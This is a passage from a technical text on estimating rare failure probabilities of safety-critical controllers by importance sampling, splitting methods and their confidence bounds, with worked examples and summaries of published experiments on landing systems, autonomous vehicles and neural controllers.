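Importance sampling saves runs only if the tester knows roughly which conditions make a controller fail. If the tester chooses the conditions well, several hundred runs can replace a hundred billion plain ones, but a poor choice can require more runs than plain sampling.

### The estimator and its variance

Let x stand for all the random values in one trajectory, from the starting position to the last gust, and let f(x) be the nominal density. The tester draws N independent trajectories from a proposal distribution with density g(x) and gives each one an importance weight

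w(x) = f(x) ÷ g(x)

The estimate of p adds up the weights of the runs that fail and divides by N:

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ (over failing runs) w(xᵢ)

Suppose one landing in 10,000 has strong gusts, and the controller fails in 1% of those landings and in no others, so p is 10⁻⁶. The tester simulates strong gusts in half of all runs. Each of these runs has weight 10⁻⁴ ÷ 0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁴. Out of 10,000 runs, about 5,000 have strong gusts and about 50 of those fail. The weights of the failed runs add up to about 0.01, and dividing by the 10,000 runs gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁶ for p.

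The estimate is unbiased for any proposal g, provided g is positive wherever a failure can occur in operation. On average, one run contributes the integral of w(x)g(x) over all failures. Since w(x)g(x) = f(x), this integral is the nominal probability of failure, p.

The variance does depend on the proposal. The mean square of one run's contribution is the integral of w(x)²g(x) over all failures, which equals the integral of w(x)f(x). This is p × w̄, where w̄ is the average weight of failures as they occur in operation. The relative error of the estimate is therefore

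√( (w̄/p − 1) ÷ N )

Under plain sampling every weight is 1, so importance sampling cuts the number of runs by a factor of about 1/w̄. In the gust example w̄ is 2 × 10⁻⁴, so a relative error of 10% takes about 20,000 runs instead of 100 million. If the proposal makes the common failures rarer, w̄ exceeds 1 and plain sampling needs fewer runs.

A single failure with a large weight can greatly change the estimate. In the gust example, a landing in calm air has a weight of about 2, so one unexpected failure in calm air among the 10,000 runs would raise the estimate from 10⁻⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻⁴.

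The ideal proposal is the nominal distribution restricted to failures, with density f(x)/p for trajectories that fail and zero for all others. Every run then fails and has weight p, so a single run gives the exact answer. Testers cannot use this proposal directly, because computing its weights requires p, the probability they are trying to estimate, and sampling from it requires knowing which trajectories fail. In practice, they look for a distribution that resembles the ideal one and is easy to sample from.

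### A failure six standard deviations out

The simplest example has one random value X, which follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails if X ≥ 6. Then p is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. As a proposal, take a Gaussian with the same standard deviation but centered at μ. The weight is e^(−μx + μ²/2), and the number of runs for a 10% relative error works out to

N = 100 × ( e^(μ²) Φ(−6 − μ) ÷ p² − 1 )

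where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value lies below z.

| Center μ of the proposal | Share of runs that fail | Runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 10⁻⁹ | 100 billion |
| 3 | 0.13% | 94,000 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 6,900 |
| 6 | 50% | 690 |
| 8 | 97.7% | 4,900 |
| 10 | 99.997% | 1.8 million |

When the proposal is centered at 10, nearly every run fails, but the tester needs 2,600 times as many runs as when it is centered at 6. In operation, 85% of failures have X between 6 and 6.3, just past the limit. The proposal centered at 10 produces a value in that range less than once in 10,000 runs, but the estimate depends mostly on those few runs.

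Using only 690 runs also requires knowing that failures lie only on the positive side. If the system also failed at X ≤ −6, the same runs would almost certainly miss those failures, and the estimate would be half the true p. Confidence bounds for importance sampling therefore need extra care.

### Weights over a long trajectory

A landing involves thousands of random values. In Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, the proposal changes only the disturbances, and the weight of a trajectory is a product over its time steps:

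w = Π (from t = 1 to T) d(xₜ | sₜ) ÷ g(xₜ | sₜ)

Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t, sₜ is the system's state, and d is the nominal density of the disturbance in that state. The controller and the flight dynamics appear in both the nominal and proposal densities of the trajectory, so they cancel. The tester needs to compute how likely each gust was but can treat the rest of the simulator as a black box.

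Over a long horizon, the product can vary enormously from run to run. Suppose a landing fails if the average of its last 100 gusts is six standard deviations above normal, so that p is again about 10⁻⁹. Raising each of those gusts by 0.6 of its own standard deviation moves their average by six standard deviations, and 690 runs are enough, as before. Now suppose the tester does not know that only the last 100 gusts matter and also raises the other 1,100 by a tenth of a standard deviation each. Each needless change multiplies the mean square weight by e^0.01, so together they multiply it by e¹¹, or about 60,000, and the tester needs 47 million runs.

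A large number of random values is therefore harmless if the proposal leaves the distribution of the irrelevant ones unchanged. Otherwise most runs get negligible weights and a few account for almost all of the total. A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², which is N when all N runs have equal weight and 1 when a single run has all the weight. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, suggests a version based on entropy for cases where the variance of the weights is infinite. Either version can be misleadingly high when the sample does not yet include the heaviest weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, make the same criticism of estimating the variance from the simulated runs.

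### How many runs a proposal needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis measure the quality of a proposal by its relative entropy from the ideal one. For failure probabilities, this is

D = average of ln( w(x) ÷ p ) over failures as they occur in operation

and the required number of runs is roughly e^D. Under plain sampling w is 1, so e^D is 1/p. For the ideal proposal w is p, so D is 0 and one run is enough. In the Gaussian example, e^D is about 6 with the center at 6 and about 9,400 with the center at 10. These are the numbers at which the estimate starts to be informative, just as plain sampling with 1/p runs has a relative error of 100%. Reducing the error to 10% takes on the order of a hundred times more.

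Their theorem has two halves. If N = e^(D+t), the average size of the relative error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr( ln(w/p) > D + t/2 )

where the probability is again over failures as they occur in operation. If instead N = e^(D−t), the chance that the estimate reaches even a fraction 1 − δ of the true p is at most

e^(−t/2) + Pr( ln(w/p) ≤ D − t/2 ) ÷ (1 − δ)

If ln(w/p) does not vary much between failures, a tester who uses too few runs will usually underestimate the failure probability p, making the system look safer than it is.

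The entropy rule can give a far smaller number of runs than the variance does. In the landing example, the needless changes to 1,100 gusts add 5.5 to D, which multiplies e^D by about 245, while the variance grows by a factor of 60,000. The difference comes from extremely large weights that are too rare to appear in most campaigns. The entropy rule is also less precise here, because ln(w/p) typically varies by about 3.4 between failures, a factor of 30 in the weight.

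The theorem compares the proposal with the failures, not with the whole nominal distribution. Sanz-Alonso's necessary sample sizes are for the harder task of reproducing averages over the whole nominal distribution. The entropy version of that requirement would call for about e¹⁸, or 66 million, runs from the proposal centered at 6. The tester needs only 690 because the only goal is to estimate p.

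Beh and colleagues replaced the rough threshold with an exact condition in November 2026. They consider a sequence of problems in which p may shrink while N, the proposal and the number of random values change. The ratio p̂/p approaches 1 if and only if

w(x) ÷ (Np) → 0

for failures x drawn from the nominal distribution. Drawing such a failure once adds w/N to the estimate, so the condition means that no typical failure may account for a noticeable share of p by itself. For plain sampling it reduces to Np growing without limit.

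This condition is stricter than the earlier requirement that Nq grow without limit, where q is the failure probability under the proposal. A growing Nq only makes it unlikely that a campaign will have no failures and give an estimate of zero. With the proposal centered at 10, almost all runs in a 1,000-run campaign fail, but 93% of such campaigns contain no run between 6 and 6.3, where most real failures lie. A high crash count is therefore not enough to show that a proposal is good.

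Beh and colleagues also work out the Gaussian that minimizes D when failures lie beyond a flat boundary. It has the same mean and variance as the failures, so for X ≥ 6 it is centered at 6.16 with a standard deviation of 0.155. As failures become rarer, e^D for this proposal approaches 1.5, so the number of runs no longer has to grow in proportion to 1/p. But the variance of the estimate is infinite, because the proposal's density falls so steeply that failures far beyond 6 have enormous weights. They conjecture that once there are enough runs for plain sampling to work, it may converge faster than this proposal.

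Their formulas also show how much aiming in the wrong direction increases e^D when there are many random values. If the tester shifts a Gaussian proposal by six standard deviations but 30 degrees away from the most likely failure, e^D rises more than a hundredfold.

### Aiming at the likeliest failure

One way to find the right direction is to search for the most likely failure and center the proposal there. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, show that this standard method still needs more runs as failures become rarer, although the number grows slowly. Halving the standard deviation of the noise roughly doubles the number of runs. In the Gaussian example, moving the failure threshold from 6 to 12 has the same effect, lowering p to 2 × 10⁻³³ and raising N from 690 to about 1,400.

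They improve the method by using the shape of the failure region near that point. Just past the boundary, the probability density falls almost exponentially, so they draw the distance past the boundary from an exponential distribution and adjust for the boundary's curvature. In the one-dimensional example, a tester could draw X as 6 plus an exponential variable with mean 1/6. The weights are then nearly equal, and a single run estimates p with a relative error of about 5%.

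Li and colleagues compared six samplers on a two-variable system with 2,000 time steps and 4,000 random inputs, using 100,000 trajectories to estimate each failure probability, the smallest of which was 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. The relative error of their new proposal shrank as failures became rarer. This result requires a smooth failure boundary, gradients of the outcome with respect to the random inputs, and a single most likely failure that dominates all others. If another failure matters as much, the method can have a higher variance than plain sampling. A neural controller that changes its command abruptly, like the one Bak and Tran found in ACAS Xu, could violate the smoothness condition.

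### Learning a proposal from simulated runs

The cross-entropy method needs no gradients, but it does need a number that measures how close each run came to failing. The tester chooses a family of distributions, such as Gaussians with adjustable means, and looks for the member with the smallest D. At first hardly any runs fail, so the method starts with an easier target:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal.
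2. Take the worst few percent as temporary failures.
3. Fit the proposal to those runs, using their importance weights.
4. Repeat until the temporary failures are as severe as real ones, then draw fresh runs for the estimate.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applies importance sampling to neural networks that drive a simulated car among five others on a two-kilometer stretch of highway. The roughly 500 random inputs include starting positions, speeds and 404 weights of the network that imitates human drivers. A run counts as dangerous if the time to collision falls below a threshold. Under the learned proposal, the other vehicles box the car in, and those behind it drive 20% faster.

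For a car that steered mainly by lidar, 1.3 million plain runs gave a failure probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ at the strictest threshold. With 100,000 runs from the learned proposal, the standard error was 0.9 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ for the same number of plain runs. Across thresholds and settings, importance sampling reduced the variance by a factor of 2 to 16. But learning this proposal took another 500,000 runs. Plain sampling with all 600,000 would have had a standard error of about 0.45 × 10⁻⁵, so importance sampling saved no runs for this one estimate. It did better for a network that steered from camera images, where the learning phase took only 20,000 runs and 50,000 further runs gave a standard error of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ for plain sampling.

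If each test reports only pass or fail, the tester can't identify the worst few percent of runs. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) solved this with a network that predicts h(x), the probability of failure from starting condition x. They trained it on records from earlier versions of the same controller, saved during training, which failed more often. They then drew starting conditions from the nominal distribution and kept each one with probability √h(x). The square root gives the lowest variance when the tester controls only the starting condition and the rest of the run is random.

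On a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and fell about once in 110,000 episodes, plain sampling needed 510,000 episodes to estimate the failure probability p within a factor of three with 95% probability. Importance sampling guided by a failure predictor needed 15,000. On a simulated driving task, the numbers were 11,000 and 750. Finding a single fall of the humanoid took 33 episodes on average with the predictor, instead of 110,000. That is about a 3,300-fold reduction, compared with only 34-fold for estimating p, because an estimate has to cover all the ways of failing in the right proportions.

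The method assumes that weaker versions of the controller fail in similar ways to the final one. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the failures are unrelated. They suggest also running plain sampling and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of sampling.

### Proposals that react to the state

A proposal that applies the same change at every step, regardless of the system's state, cannot cover failures in opposite directions. Delecki and colleagues demonstrate this with an inverted pendulum that can fall to the left or to the right. A cross-entropy proposal learned to push it only one way and underestimated p by about half. Their own proposal uses a neural network to set the mean and spread of the next disturbance based on the current state. It learned to push the pendulum further the way it was already leaning,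 so it found falls in both directions.

The training procedure keeps a set of trajectories and repeatedly proposes replacements drawn from the current network. A replacement always enters the set if its weight is higher than that of the trajectory it would replace. If its weight is lower, it enters with a probability equal to the ratio of the new weight to the old one. The training weights give near misses some weight, because otherwise nearly every replacement would have a weight of zero. The procedure then fits the network to the updated set.

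Each estimate used 50,000 runs, including training runs, and each experiment was repeated ten times. The table gives the mean absolute relative error.

| System | Steps | p | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 100 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
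| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 200 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The reference values came from ten million plain runs. For the pendulum, these included about 200 failures, which gives the reference a relative error of about 7%, so this comparison could not have shown better accuracy than the 6% in the table. The pendulum's controller follows fixed rules, and the car uses a standard formula for keeping its distance. The method uses only the controller's behavior, so it could also test a neural controller, but these results do not show how a network's more irregular failures would affect it.

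Most moments in traffic are uneventful, and a proposal distribution can leave their probabilities unchanged, so each contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the importance weight. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* uses importance sampling to estimate a car's accident rate among other vehicles that mostly drive normally but sometimes make hostile maneuvers. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to choose those maneuvers, using only safety-critical data (Michigan Engineering, 2023). They report that this made testing a thousand to a hundred thousand times faster. They also tested a real automated car on a track, using augmented reality to surround it with simulated traffic.

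### Estimating from a surrogate model

If each run takes a lot of computing time, the tester can estimate p from a statistical model that is faster to evaluate, as Moss and colleagues did for their runway detector. They used a Gaussian process, which predicts the chance of failure at each point and the uncertainty of that prediction. They chose the next tests using three rules. The first picks points where the model is uncertain, the second refines the predicted edge of the failure region, and the third draws likely points from inside that region.

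The input had only two dimensions, the distance to the runway and the angle of approach. Of 999 simulated images, 571 were failures, whereas plain sampling would have produced about six. The estimate of the failure probability p, 5.8 × 10⁻³, settled after just over 400 images. Plain sampling would have needed about 17,000 images to estimate p with a relative error of 10%.

This saving means losing the guarantee that makes importance sampling attractive. For a deterministic system, Moss and colleagues apply the weights to the model's predictions on a grid of 250,000 points, not to the detector's actual results. If the model wrongly predicts success in some region, the estimate omits the failures there, and evaluating the model at more points does not recover them. The tester has to assume that nearby inputs give similar results, which is easier to defend with two input variables than with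 the thousands in a simulated landing.

### How far the published gains reach

The rarest failure with a reported p in the neural network experiments was the humanoid's fall, at about 9 × 10⁻⁶. If the 34-fold reduction in runs carried over to p = 10⁻⁹, a relative error of 10% would still take about three billion runs. The Gaussian example shows that much larger reductions are possible for rarer failures, and Li and colleagues achieved them on systems whose equations they could differentiate. But for a black-box controller, a good proposal is harder to learn when failures are rarer, because the early runs contain fewer of them.

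A developer can reuse what was learned in one test in later ones. O'Kelly and colleagues tuned their settings on the lidar network and reused them for the camera network, and a team that retrains its landing controller could start from the proposal it learned for the previous version. The weights keep the estimate unbiased even if the new version fails differently. But if retraining has moved the failures to conditions that the old proposal rarely produces, most campaigns will miss them and underestimate the new controller's failure probability.

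## Splitting a rare failure into a chain of likelier events

Splitting methods keep the most dangerous runs, generate new runs from them, and repeat until the runs reach failure. Unlike the cross-entropy method, they do not require the tester to choose a family of proposal distributions.

*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) explains the idea with coin flips. The probability of thirty heads in a row is about one in a billion. But a tester who can resume from a series that began with heads only has to estimate a probability of one half, thirty times.

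### From ordinary runs to failures

Splitting needs a score that measures how close each run came to failing. For the landing controller, this could be the aircraft's greatest distance from the center line, or a robustness margin, which is a signed distance from violating the requirement. With 1,000 runs per level and a fraction p₀ of 0.1, the procedure is:

1. Draw 1,000 runs from the nominal distribution and score them.
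2. Keep the worst 100. The mildest score among them becomes the level.
3. Generate 900 more runs beyond that level, starting from the 100 survivors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the runs are real failures.
5. Multiply the fractions: 0.1 for each level passed, then the share of failures among the last 1,000 runs.

The product estimates p because

p = Pr(F₁) × Pr(F₂ | F₁) × … × Pr(F_K | F_(K−1))

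where F₁ to F_(K−1) are the events that a run passes each level, and F_K is failure.

The method dates to Kahn and Harris's 1951 work on particles passing through a barrier. Early versions fixed the levels in advance, which requires knowing the system well. Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, proposed choosing them during the run. Structural engineers call the adaptive method subset simulation, and probabilists call it adaptive multilevel splitting. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats the two as one method and notes that the variance is lowest when every level has the same conditional probability. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) puts the usual choice of this probability, p₀, between 0.1 and 0.3.

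Step 3, the difficult one, usually relies on the Metropolis algorithm, which slightly changes a survivor's random values and simulates the landing again. The algorithm rejects the new run if it falls short of the level, and may also reject it if the new values are less likely under the nominal distribution. After a rejection, it counts the old run again. Changing all 1,200 gusts at once usually makes the whole list much less likely, so the algorithm rejects nearly every new run and keeps repeating the old one. Subset simulation therefore uses a modified version that accepts or rejects the change to each value separately.

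The tester can also branch a run by saving the aircraft's state when it passes the level, then continuing several copies with different random gusts. The simulator must be able to restore a saved state and draw new random values afterwards. If only the starting state is random, every copy repeats the same landing, so the tester has to change the starting values instead.

### The cost under ideal conditions

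If all runs at a level were independent, estimating a fraction p₀ from N of them would have a relative variance of (1 − p₀)/(p₀N). For large N, the relative variances of the K factors add up, so the square of the relative error is about

K(1 − p₀) ÷ (p₀N)

For p = 10⁻⁹, nine levels with probability 0.1 and 1,000 runs each give a squared relative error of 0.081, or a relative error of 28%. The first level takes 1,000 new runs and the other eight take 900 each, 8,200 in total. Plain sampling would need about 12 billion runs for the same error. For a fixed relative error, the total grows with the square of the number of levels, K, so going from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ roughly doubles the number of runs, while plain sampling would need a thousand times as many.

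In *Failure Probability Analysis of an Automatic Landing System*, Mumm, Löbl and Holzapfel (2016) tested a system that the Technical University of Munich had developed for a small aircraft. They varied the wind, turbulence, gusts, ground effect and altimeter error, using 500 runs per level and at most 3,500 for each requirement. The relative error at 10⁻⁶ was about 35%, close to the 33% given by the formula above. Plain sampling would have needed about eight million runs to achieve the same error.

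They looked for the angles that the aircraft exceeds at touchdown with probability 10⁻⁶. These were 2.5° between its nose and the runway and 3.6° of bank, both against a limit of 5°. However, they cut off the mean wind at 5 knots, although the distribution they took from the European rules has a standard deviation of about 13 knots in each direction, so the result leaves out most of the winds that the rules require. For the nose angle, the simulation stopped before any run reached the limit, so the conclusion depends on larger angles becoming rarer without a sudden jump. That is plausible for the conventional flight dynamics they describe, but less so for a neural network that can switch commands abruptly.

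In *Efficient Estimation of Probability of Exceeding Performance Limits for Automatic Landing Systems*, Mishra, Schwaiger and colleagues (2022) later applied the method to the university's DA42 research aircraft, using a simulation that included its navigation system and sensors. They put the certification limits at 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

### Correlated runs

Runs made by small changes resemble the runs they came from, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent ones. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis* (2017) accounts for this with a correction to each level after the first, which multiplies its variance by 1 + γ, where

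γ = 2 × Σ (from k = 1 to 1/p₀ − 1) (1 − kp₀) ρ(k)

Here ρ(k) is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs k steps apart in the same chain. If ρ(k) = 0.8ᵏ, γ is 4.4. The relative error in the nine-level example then rises from 28% to 63%, and the tester needs five times as many runs to bring it back to 28%.

Taking more Metropolis steps between the counted runs reduces the correlation between them, but each step requires a simulation. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, could take many steps because they tested a small network by itself. The network had six inputs and predicted whether two cars would collide. Of 500 properties the network was supposed to satisfy, 172 had violations. Splitting found violations of all 172, while ten billion plain samples missed eight of them. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds,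 compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

The experiments used 10,000 samples per level and 1,000 Metropolis steps per sample, or about 50 million evaluations for p = 10⁻⁶. If every evaluation were a simulated landing, this would be far more than the three million failure-free runs needed to certify 10⁻⁶ by plain counting. Using only 100 steps per sample changed the results little, but would still require about five million landings.

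When a property has no violations, the levels never reach failure, so Webb and colleagues stop and report zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. This zero is an estimate without a confidence level, since the samples may have missed a violation.

### Failures that the score does not foresee

Suppose the landing controller leaves the runway in two cases. One is a crosswind at least five standard deviations above its mean (probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷). The other is glare from a low sun at least 4.5 standard deviations above its mean (probability 3.4 × 10⁻⁶), and weaker glare has no effect. If the score is the distance from the center line, each level keeps the runs with stronger crosswind, while the glare in those runs stays ordinary.

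The tester reaches failure after about 6,400 runs and reports p = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, with a relative error of about 24% by the ideal formula. The true p is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. In about 98% of campaigns, no run has enough glare to cause a failure, so the estimate is about 13 times too low and a controller that misses the 10⁻⁶ target appears to meet it.

The score in this example violates an assumption stated in *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020), that the region beyond each level gradually takes on the shape of the real failure region. However, *Adaptive multilevel splitting techniques*, an abstract for a talk, reports that splitting is unbiased for any score and any number of runs. In the example, about one campaign in 300 includes a glare failure among its first 1,000 runs and gives an estimate near 10⁻³. These rare, large overestimates balance the many low estimates,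 so a tester who runs only one campaign will probably get an estimate that is too low.

Splitting can also miss a failure region that the score does detect. If 1% of the runs that pass the first level lead toward a second kind of failure, a sample of 100 independent survivors has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The later levels then have no runs that lead toward that failure, even if it accounts for most of p. With 1,000 survivors, the chance falls to about 0.004%.

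Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, address this problem with subset adaptive importance sampling, which replaces the Markov chains with importance sampling from several Gaussian proposals. At each level, they take the worst runs from every proposal, so that no single proposal determines the next level, and refit the proposals to the most dangerous runs.

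On a test problem with four failure regions and p = 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, an older cross-entropy method found only two of the regions. With six proposals and 200 samples from each per level, its relative error was 180%, compared with 3.5% for the new method. All four test problems were mathematical formulas rather than control systems, with failure probabilities between about 10⁻² and 10⁻⁵. The new method gives an estimate without a confidence bound.

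### Results on neural controllers

In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) compared splitting with plain sampling on complete control loops. Their own method replaces the sharp cutoff at each level with weights that rise gradually as runs get more dangerous. It uses the gradient of the score to move runs toward failure, and trains a neural network at each level to reshape the input space so the Markov chain can move through it more easily.

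Each method had a budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator evaluations. The table gives each method's relative error, converted from its mean-square error over ten trials. For the racing cars, the relative errors include only random variation between trials.

| System | p | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
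| Rocket landing, second design | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Car climbing a hill, neural controller | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing car, first neural controller | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing car, second neural controller | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting worked well on the rockets, which use standard control laws and have 100 random wind inputs, but it helped little on the three neural controllers. Earlier researchers proved that the hill-climbing controller works from every starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, which produced failures in a thin, irregular region where the Markov chain moved poorly.

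Splitting was probably about as accurate as plain sampling on this controller, although it appears to do worse. At p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, even 100,000 plain runs should have a relative error of 79%, well above the 49% measured over ten trials, so plain sampling's apparent advantage may be partly luck.

### Learning the score

An engineer who does not know how a network fails may not be able to write a good score. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns a score from examples labeled as failures or normal cases. A neural network turns each example into a list of numbers so that failures and normal cases lie apart. One of its scores measures how far a new case lies along the line from the average normal case to the average failure.

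They tested the method on 100 images of handwritten digits, estimating how often small changes to an image alter the network's answer. Plain sampling gave an average probability of 4.03 × 10⁻³. The five best learned scores gave estimates between 4.02 and 4.03 × 10⁻³, while subset simulation with a conventional score gave 9.6 × 10⁻³. These results show how much the score matters, but the failures were too common to test how well the method handles rare ones. At a probability of 4 × 10⁻³, plain sampling needs only about 25,000 runs for a relative error of 10%.

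Wang and colleagues also applied the method to attacks on language models, but not to control systems. The tester of a good landing controller might have no failures to label, but earlier versions of the controller could supply some, as in Uesato and colleagues' method.

### Confidence bounds from splitting

SCARCE has a bound that holds for a finite number of runs, even if the tester decides when to stop after seeing the results. With probability at least 1 − δ, the running estimate at every level is at most 1/δ times the true probability of reaching that level. Wang and colleagues call this an upper bound, but it is an upper bound on the estimate, so it gives only a lower bound on p. With δ = 0.05, for example, an estimate of 10⁻⁶ implies that p is at least 5 × 10⁻⁸. Certification needs an upper bound on p, which this result does not provide. The proof also assumes that the estimate at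 each level is not too high on average, which the Markov chains do not ensure.

Sinha and colleagues prove an error formula for neural bridge sampling, but it holds only in the limit of many runs and well-mixed chains, so it does not give a confidence bound for a particular test campaign.

Splitting can give the kind of bound certification needs if every new run is an exact, independent draw from beyond the current level. Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011), in *Simulation and estimation of extreme quantiles and extreme probabilities*, derive the exact distribution of the estimate for an algorithm of this kind. In the simplest version, the tester starts with N runs, replaces the least dangerous run with a more dangerous new one, and repeats until all N runs fail. If the score varies continuously, the number of replacements follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p).

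With 30 starting runs and p = 10⁻⁶, the mean number of replacements is 414, and the chance of needing 449 or more is just under 5%. A tester who makes 449 replacements before all 30 runs fail can therefore certify p ≤ 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence, after about 480 runs instead of three million. A controller with a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ would pass this test about 95% of the time.

This is consistent with the hidden-cell argument, because the black-box tester cannot efficiently make exact draws. If the controller fails only in one cell with probability 10⁻⁶, an exact draw from the most dangerous 10⁻⁵ of runs lands in that cell one time in ten. A Markov chain finds the cell only if one of its small changes leads there.

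*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) has the same limitation. It uses splitting to test whether a network's failure probability is below a critical level. Its guarantees hold for a finite sample size, but with so few evaluations they cannot hold for every possible network unless the samples come from the right distribution. To rely on such a bound for a landing controller, a tester has to show that the chains reach every important failure region.

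## High-confidence upper bounds from importance sampling

Testers usually calculate the error of an importance sampling estimate from the same runs that produced the estimate. If the proposal misses a failure region, the calculated error can be small even though the estimate is several times too low. An upper bound for certification has to allow for failures that none of the runs reached.

### A precise estimate that is seven times too low

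In the earlier Gaussian example, the system failed if X ≥ 6 and the tester drew from a proposal centered at 6. Suppose the system also fails if X ≤ −5.7. This second region has a probability of 6.0 × 10⁻⁹, six times that of the first, so p is 7.0 × 10⁻⁹. The proposal produces a value in the second region about once in 10³¹ runs.

In a campaign of 690 runs, about 345 fail, all of them with X ≥ 6. The estimate is about 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, with a calculated relative error of about 10%. The usual 95% upper bound, which treats the estimate as normally distributed, is about 1.15 × 10⁻⁹, a sixth of the true p. A tester with a target of 2 × 10⁻⁹ would pass this system in almost every campaign, although the procedure is supposed to pass a system that exceeds the target at most 5% of the time.

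The estimator is still unbiased. A run that reached the second region would have a weight of at least 4.7 × 10²², and such runs would offset the low estimates if it were possible to simulate enough of them.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai et al., 2021) proves that this happens generally. In its theorem, the system fails if X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centered at γ. As γ grows, the true relative variance of the estimate grows exponentially. But if the number of runs grows only as a power of γ, the estimate almost always settles near the probability of X ≥ γ alone, and the relative variance calculated from the runs stays small. In the example above, where γ is 6 and k is 0.95, the relative variance of a single run appears to be about 7 but is actually about 5 × 10³¹.

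The normal intervals that Bai and Lam studied for plain failure counts become reliable as failures accumulate. Here the tester has seen hundreds of failures, but further runs only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, explain that with too few runs, the estimator approximates the probability of only the part of the failure region that the proposal can reach in that many runs. In their example, failures occur on both sides and the proposal is aimed at one of them. Accuracy first improves as the number of runs increases, then stays flat over a wide range, and improves again only when some runs reach the other side.

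The true variance can also make a good estimate look useless. Suppose the second region is X ≤ −12, with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³³. Missing it hardly matters, and 690 runs still estimate p to within about 10%. But because a run in that region would have an enormous weight, the variance formula gives a requirement of 4 × 10²⁶ runs. Choi and Glynn conclude that variance alone cannot determine which of two estimators is better, since that also depends on the number of runs available and the accuracy the tester needs.

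### Checks that fail to detect the missing region

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a small calculated variance is weak evidence of accuracy. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the calculated variance will very probably have fallen below that tolerance. But the number of runs that an accurate estimate needs depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large. The theorem is mainly of conceptual interest, because the sample size it guarantees is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1. They also give a practical example with a million samples, in which the calculated error stays small while the estimate is far from the correct value.

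Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking instead how much of the total weight comes from the single heaviest run, averaged over repeated simulations. If this share is below, say, 1%, the tester accepts the sample size. In the example with failures at X ≥ 6 and X ≤ −5.7, the heaviest failing run contributes less than 1% after 2,000 runs, so the estimate passes this check even though it is seven times too low. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample, in which the proposal spreads its runs evenly over a large number of points, but one point carries half of the probability that matters. Until a run reaches that point, all the weights are equal and show no sign of a problem.

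Another check uses the weights of all runs, including those that passed. These weights should average about 1, and *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) uses this average as a diagnostic alongside the effective sample size. In the Gaussian example, the weights of 690 runs usually average less than 0.1, so the check flags a problem. However, it would also do so if X ≥ 6 were the only failure region and the estimate were correct, because a low average shows only that the proposal rarely samples ordinary conditions, not whether the system fails in any of them.

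### Keeping a share of nominal runs

A defensive mixture limits the damage from a poor proposal by drawing some of the runs from the nominal distribution. If h is a distribution aimed at the suspected failures and f is the nominal density, the proposal becomes

g(x) = α h(x) + (1 − α) f(x)

For each run, the tester draws from h with probability α and from f otherwise. The weight is f(x)/g(x) in both cases. Since g(x) is never less than (1 − α) f(x), no weight can exceed

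W = 1 ÷ (1 − α)

With α = 0.15, as in an experiment by Dietrich and colleagues, W is 1.18.

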